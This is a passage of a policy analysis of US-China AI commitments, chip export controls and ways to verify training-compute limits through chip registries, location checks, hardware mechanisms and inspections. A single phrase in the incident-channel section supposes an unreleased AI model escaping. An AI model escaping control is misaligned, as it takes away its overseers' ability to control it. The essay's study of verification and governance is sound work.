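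### How much the commitments ask of each government

People who think chips and AI rules are linked can reply that these understandings were too easy to keep. A government might agree to attend a meeting during a chip dispute but refuse to limit its best AI models. The table compares what a government would give up under each commitment and whether the other side could check compliance.

| Commitment | Likely cost | Could the other side check it? | Limits compute? |
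|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Low | Hardly | No |
| AI dialogue | Officials' time | Yes, by attending | No |
| Incident channel | Embarrassment and some secrecy | Only if it learns of the incident another way | No |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Low now, perhaps high later | Hardly | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown until someone defines them | Unknown | Nothing announced |

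The military understanding is the hardest to dismiss. For now, both countries can probably keep humans in charge of major operations without giving up much. But if automated weapons become much faster than human commanders, a country that keeps its promise could lose a battle to one that doesn't. Each country would also have to trust the other to keep the promise, because an outside observer usually can't tell whether a person or a program approved an attack.

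A useful warning through the incident channel could also reveal sensitive information, such as what an unreleased model can do or how it escaped. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports. This would help officials get used to working together, but the governments would still avoid the most difficult disclosures.

The understandings still have value, just as a hotline can prevent a war without limiting anyone's weapons. But they leave largely untested the linkage argument, which is mainly about limits on AI development.

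Bessent's remarks show why such limits would be harder to separate from the chip dispute. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the CNBC interview about military AI, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who believes this can agree to keep humans in charge of weapons, but he could hardly agree to slow American laboratories without asking how many chips China had.

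### An agreement that would test the link

A proper test would need an agreement that stops companies from doing something they would otherwise do and lets each country check the other's compliance. The clearest example is a shared limit on the compute used to train a model.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. If both sites used their chips equally well, a training run that took one month at Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. If the two governments agreed to cap training runs at that size, Beijing would want to know whether it could buy enough chips to reach the cap sooner. Washington would want to know how far China's chip supply would let it exceed the cap if it broke the agreement.

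If Bessent's separation also applies to limits of this kind, Washington and Beijing should be able to agree on a ceiling without settling how many chips China can buy, and the agreement should survive the next round of export controls. If the linkage argument is right, Beijing will ask for chips in return for agreeing, or will stop complying when Washington tightens chip controls again.

A failure to agree would be weaker evidence about whether chips and AI rules are linked, because talks could fail even if nobody cared about chips. Trump opposes strong regulation, and Beijing may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres. Each side's requests and offers would be more useful evidence. If China asked for H200s or access to rented chips in exchange for a training limit, or the US offered them, that would be strong evidence of a link.

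Smaller agreements could partly test whether AI rules can be separated from chips. The governments could define which incidents they must report, including ones that reveal a laboratory's most advanced work. They could also share safety test results for particular models before release, which goes further than the exchange of testing practices that Bessent described. Neither measure would limit compute, but both would require a government to share information that might help its rival. If these measures continued through a serious chip dispute, the case for separating chips from at least some AI rules would be much stronger.

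### The meeting planned for Miami

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump had said Xi will attend. He said it in a Fox News interview, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. In their September list, Chinese officials had said only that the two presidents intended to attend each other's summits.

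Trade is the most urgent issue because the truce ends on 10 January 2027 and the governments still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Rare earths could also come up. In September the White House said it was working with Beijing to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The remote-access rule is also still open to change, because the comment period and the grace period for existing data centres both run past the summit. Washington could loosen the rule or delay parts of it without undoing a settled policy. Doing so in return for a Chinese commitment on AI would be the first clear exchange of chips for AI rules. If Washington instead loosened the rule to get rare earths or soybean purchases, chips would remain part of the trade bargain, as they were in Busan.

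## Can chips be used to check that AI rules are kept?

A limit on training compute is worth little unless each government can verify that the other is keeping to it. Advocates think verification is possible because few companies make AI chips. If inspectors count every chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre, they know who could do a large training run.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the task into three parts: tracking new chips, finding any that are already hidden, and making sure that chips in monitored buildings aren't used to break the rules. The concentrated supply chain helps most with new chips, because governments could track them from a handful of factories and, as a last resort, halt production at any factory that would not account for its output. Finding hidden chips is the hardest part, and the difficulty depends on how many a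 violator needs.

### How many chips a large training run takes

The number follows from a simple sum:

chips = operations in the run ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds)

Take a run of 10^26 operations, the level at which the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled a model's weights. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but in practice a training run might use about 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the run needs

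10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

At 2025 prices, these 29,000 H100 chips would cost about $900 million. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 29 megawatts continuously for more than three months.

All that power becomes heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts. It missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four of them.

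That test involved data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 29,000 in the example. They also looked at ownership records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for about 35 clusters of 29,000, so hiding a run of 10^26 operations would be hard but possible.

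### Why a fixed threshold catches less each year

Governments and researchers have proposed very different thresholds. The table applies the same sum to four of them.

| Operations in the run | Where the figure appears | H100s needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | Ban in two proposed international agreements | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10^26 | AI Diffusion Framework | 29,000 | 29 MW |
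| 10^25 | "Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^24 | Ban in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 290 | 0.3 MW |

Only the first two rows exceed the 10 megawatts at which satellites become reliable. To enforce the draft treaty's limit, inspectors would have to depend on declarations, sales records and informants.

As algorithms improve, any given capability needs fewer chips and so moves down the table. If the number needed falls to a third each year, as the draft treaty assumes, a capability that took 29,000 H100s at the end of 2026 would take fewer than 10,000 a year later and about 1,100 by the end of 2029. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but they would have far more data centres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

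With newer chips, the cluster can also be smaller. Nvidia's B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on 16-bit numbers, so fewer than 13,000 B200s could do the work of 29,000 H100s. Each B200 uses more electricity than an H100, but the smaller cluster uses less in total.

A developer may not need to put all the chips in one place either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. That is a hundredth the size of the model Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips, and it's unclear whether the technique can keep up with frontier models. If it can, a developer could divide a training run among many sites that each look like an ordinary commercial building. Customers could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none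 sees enough to report, as money launderers do with bank deposits.

Finally, training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A developer can distil a large model into a smaller one that falls below the threshold, improve an existing model with less than 1% of the compute used to train it, or run a finished model for longer on each question. Ansari concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting compute thresholds and eventually add tests of the models.

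### What each method can show

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. The ratings are "currently deployable", "near-term" (the remaining work is engineering), "requires R&D" and "speculative". The table covers the main groups of methods.

| Method | What it shows | Ansari's rating | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
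| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term | Chip designers, factories and owners |
| Data centre inspection | What is in a declared building | Currently deployable | Host government and operator |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Currently deployable | Cloud companies |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Chip designer and owner |
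| Attestation by the chip | What program it ran | Requires R&D | Chip designer, owner and developer |
| Metering or limits on the chip | How much work it has done; can also stop it | Requires R&D | Chip designers, factories and governments |

A chip registry would work like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium. Each chip would have a unique identity, and its owner would report every sale, move and disposal. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, so registering new chips is manageable. But a registry wouldn't show what a chip is computing, and it would start without the chips that were smuggled or resold before it opened.

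Inspectors can check whether the chips in the building match the registry. They can count the chips, install cameras, and compare electricity use and network traffic with what the operator has declared. They can also rerun part of a declared training job to see whether it gives the same result. Periodic visits need no new technology. According to a study that Ansari cites, the strictest form of inspection, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring, was "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

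Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Software trained on data such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to fool it. Checks on who the customer really is are less mature, and Ansari rates them near-term. None of these methods covers a company that trains on its own chips. An outsider can check that company's electricity use if the utility cooperates, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

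### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip could be in Johor but not in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

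A slow reply is harder to interpret, since the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The check therefore works best when an honest owner wants to prove that a chip has not moved. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could send the replies.

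Location checks are useful against smuggling but not against remote access, because a chip in Johor passes the check even if a laboratory in Beijing is renting it.

### Chips that report on or limit their own work

Hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or server that report on or limit its use, could fill this gap. The simplest example is a location check. More ambitious mechanisms would report on or limit what the chip computes.

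One approach is attestation, in which a protected part of the chip signs a statement about the program it has run. A developer could then prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. The H100 has the basic hardware for this, but the version that Ansari assesses did not support attestation for work shared among many chips, which frontier training requires. Nvidia had said it would add this support later.

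Another approach is to save snapshots of the model's weights during training. Inspectors would later choose a few stretches of the training, repeat the calculations from one snapshot and check whether they produce the next. This would show that the declared training took place, but researchers have not yet made the method both secure and efficient.

A chip could also meter its own work and stop when it reached a limit. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each control an essential part of the chip and need a coded licence to keep it running. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The chip could fit them, but Ansari doubts that such small circuits have enough room for protection against a determined attacker. The H100's existing performance counters could meter work more cheaply, but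 Nvidia built them for debugging and an owner could interfere with them.

Chips don't have to be tamper-proof to help check that AI rules are kept. Ansari distinguishes between companies avoiding a rule, well-funded private groups and governments. For the first two, cheating only has to cost more than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical, and the interference should leave traces that an inspector can find. Nuclear inspections rely on the same principle. A more serious danger is that a government could compromise every chip at once by tampering with the design or the factory.

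The methods that are ready mostly count and locate chips. Methods that would prove what the chips are doing still need years of research, but an agreement could come sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already control declared data centres by staying on site and switching off any chips whose work they could not verify. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would make this cheaper and let more permitted work continue, which might persuade more governments to accept it.

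### The Chip Security Act

The United States is closest to adopting the simpler kind of check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have mechanisms that show whether anyone has diverted them. The original bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), included the argument that better detection could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require the mechanisms, starting with location checks, according to Legis1.

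The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the federal government would spend about $12 million on it through 2031.

In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered another version, looser than the original, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gave the Commerce Department a year and let it choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, statements by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks using landmark servers. It also allowed the department to record each exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry of American AI chips abroad.

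The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster said that its representatives never put this in writing. His account is more plausible because Nvidia had already announced a tool in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in.

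*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, points out that a smuggler who knows when on-site auditors are coming can borrow chips or move them. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. The March version and Huizenga's both called for "periodic" audits. The Commerce Department could require some to be at short notice, but neither version obliged it to.

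The bill's prospects improved in December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed it and two other chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The House's final version included the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government had tried to keep out. None of the three was law by 9 December, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that day that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

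### When a safeguard looks like a back door

The Chip Security Act is designed to enforce American export controls, and it would be a poor model for an agreement with China. Huizenga's version applied only to chips outside the United States, so the US government would learn where foreign customers kept their Nvidia chips, but China would get no information about chips inside the United States, such as those in Tennessee.

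Beijing had already cited the danger of remote tracking and shutdown when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. The accusation served China's industrial policy, but the worry is reasonable. A chip that answers coded questions from an American server contains secrets that its Chinese owner cannot inspect, and the owner cannot easily tell what else they could be used for. Huizenga's version addressed this by stating that nothing in it directed the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a feature for disabling chips remotely, but it didn't forbid the department to require one.

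Likewise, Washington would be very unlikely to accept a report from a Huawei chip, signed by Huawei's own security circuits, as proof that China was keeping to a training limit.

Ansari describes a scheme by Petrie and colleagues in which a separate processor, sealed in an enclosure that detects tampering, monitors all data entering or leaving the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues recommend building this "guarantee processor" on open-source designs, so that engineers in both countries can examine its logic. Publishing the design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so each side would also need to pick chips at random, cut some open and compare them with the published plans.

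Control over the mechanism could also be shared. In the same scheme, a chip's licence could require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments, so that Washington alone could not switch off Chinese data centres. If the group were only the United States and China, though, each could block the other's licences. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. Petrie and colleagues also concede that fully automatic checking would probably be "perceived as a violation of sovereignty".

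Checking compliance may be easier without modifying the chips. Inspectors can attach instruments to a data centre's power supply and network cables to measure how hard the chips are working and how much data they exchange. Both governments could build and examine these instruments together, and the same equipment might work on Nvidia and Huawei chips. They could also repeat part of a training run, without handing over the model, on a small computing cluster that both sides had inspected and agreed to trust. These methods reveal less than a reporting chip would, but neither country would have to run its AI on hardware containing its rival's secrets.

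The technical work leaves much of the political problem open. Koopmanschap and Barten say they don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. They also leave out what should happen after inspectors find a violation.

### How long the method will work

Hardware-enabled mechanisms only work if someone can require chipmakers to include them. Washington could currently do so for most of the world's AI chips by ordering Nvidia and a few other companies to comply. It would lose that ability if chip production spread to countries it cannot direct.

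Ansari therefore warns of a limited window. The more advanced mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, according to a study Ansari cites, and another 4 years to spread widely enough as owners replaced older chips. If companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Amodei estimated in early 2025 that China would catch up in chipmaking in 10 to 15 years, or between 2035 and 2040. On those figures, the mechanisms would be widespread before China caught up, but a delay of a few years could change that.

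Checks built into Nvidia's chips can start to lose their value before China catches up with Nvidia, because a rule-breaker needs only enough chips for one large run. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 30 clusters of the size in the worked example. Even the lower CNAS estimate is enough for 13. A mechanism built into Nvidia's chips would cover none of these clusters, so it is already too late to rely on American chips alone to restrain China's own laboratories. Washington has more time in other countries, since Huawei has few chips to export.

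Export controls could shorten that time. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones let evasion continue. Any backfire has probably been modest so far, because shortages of memory and equipment still limit Chinese production. Chip tracking could have a similar effect, since a customer who dislikes it has a reason to buy from Huawei. Huizenga's amendment allowed for this by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if foreign chips not subject to them became plentiful enough to put American companies at a disadvantage. If that happened, the American checks might disappear just as a separate Chinese supply chain became important.

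### Inspecting Chinese factories

Verification would still be possible if China had a separate chip supply chain, because inspectors could visit Chinese factories too. An advanced chip factory is much larger and more complex than the data centres inspectors would have to find. Satellites can spot a factory under construction, and its electricity use helps show whether it is running. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories for leading AI chips to remain impractical for some years. Even if such factories became possible, they would be easier to find than hidden data centres.

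Adding China's factories to a registry would not make it much longer, but it would require Beijing's consent. Washington can use American law to put pressure on TSMC, but not on a Chinese factory that no longer needs American equipment. In return for letting inspectors in, Beijing would surely want access to American data centres. Export controls that speed up Chinese chipmaking therefore reduce what Washington can impose by itself, but they don't prevent the two governments from agreeing to inspect each other.

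Delay makes checking harder even if Beijing eventually agrees. Once every factory is under inspection, new chips can't easily disappear, so inspectors would mainly be looking for hidden chips made earlier. Each year without a registry adds to the chips they would have to account for. Both governments could start keeping complete records of their own chips now, before they agree on any limit, and exchange the records later. Records begun before either side had a training limit to evade would be more convincing.
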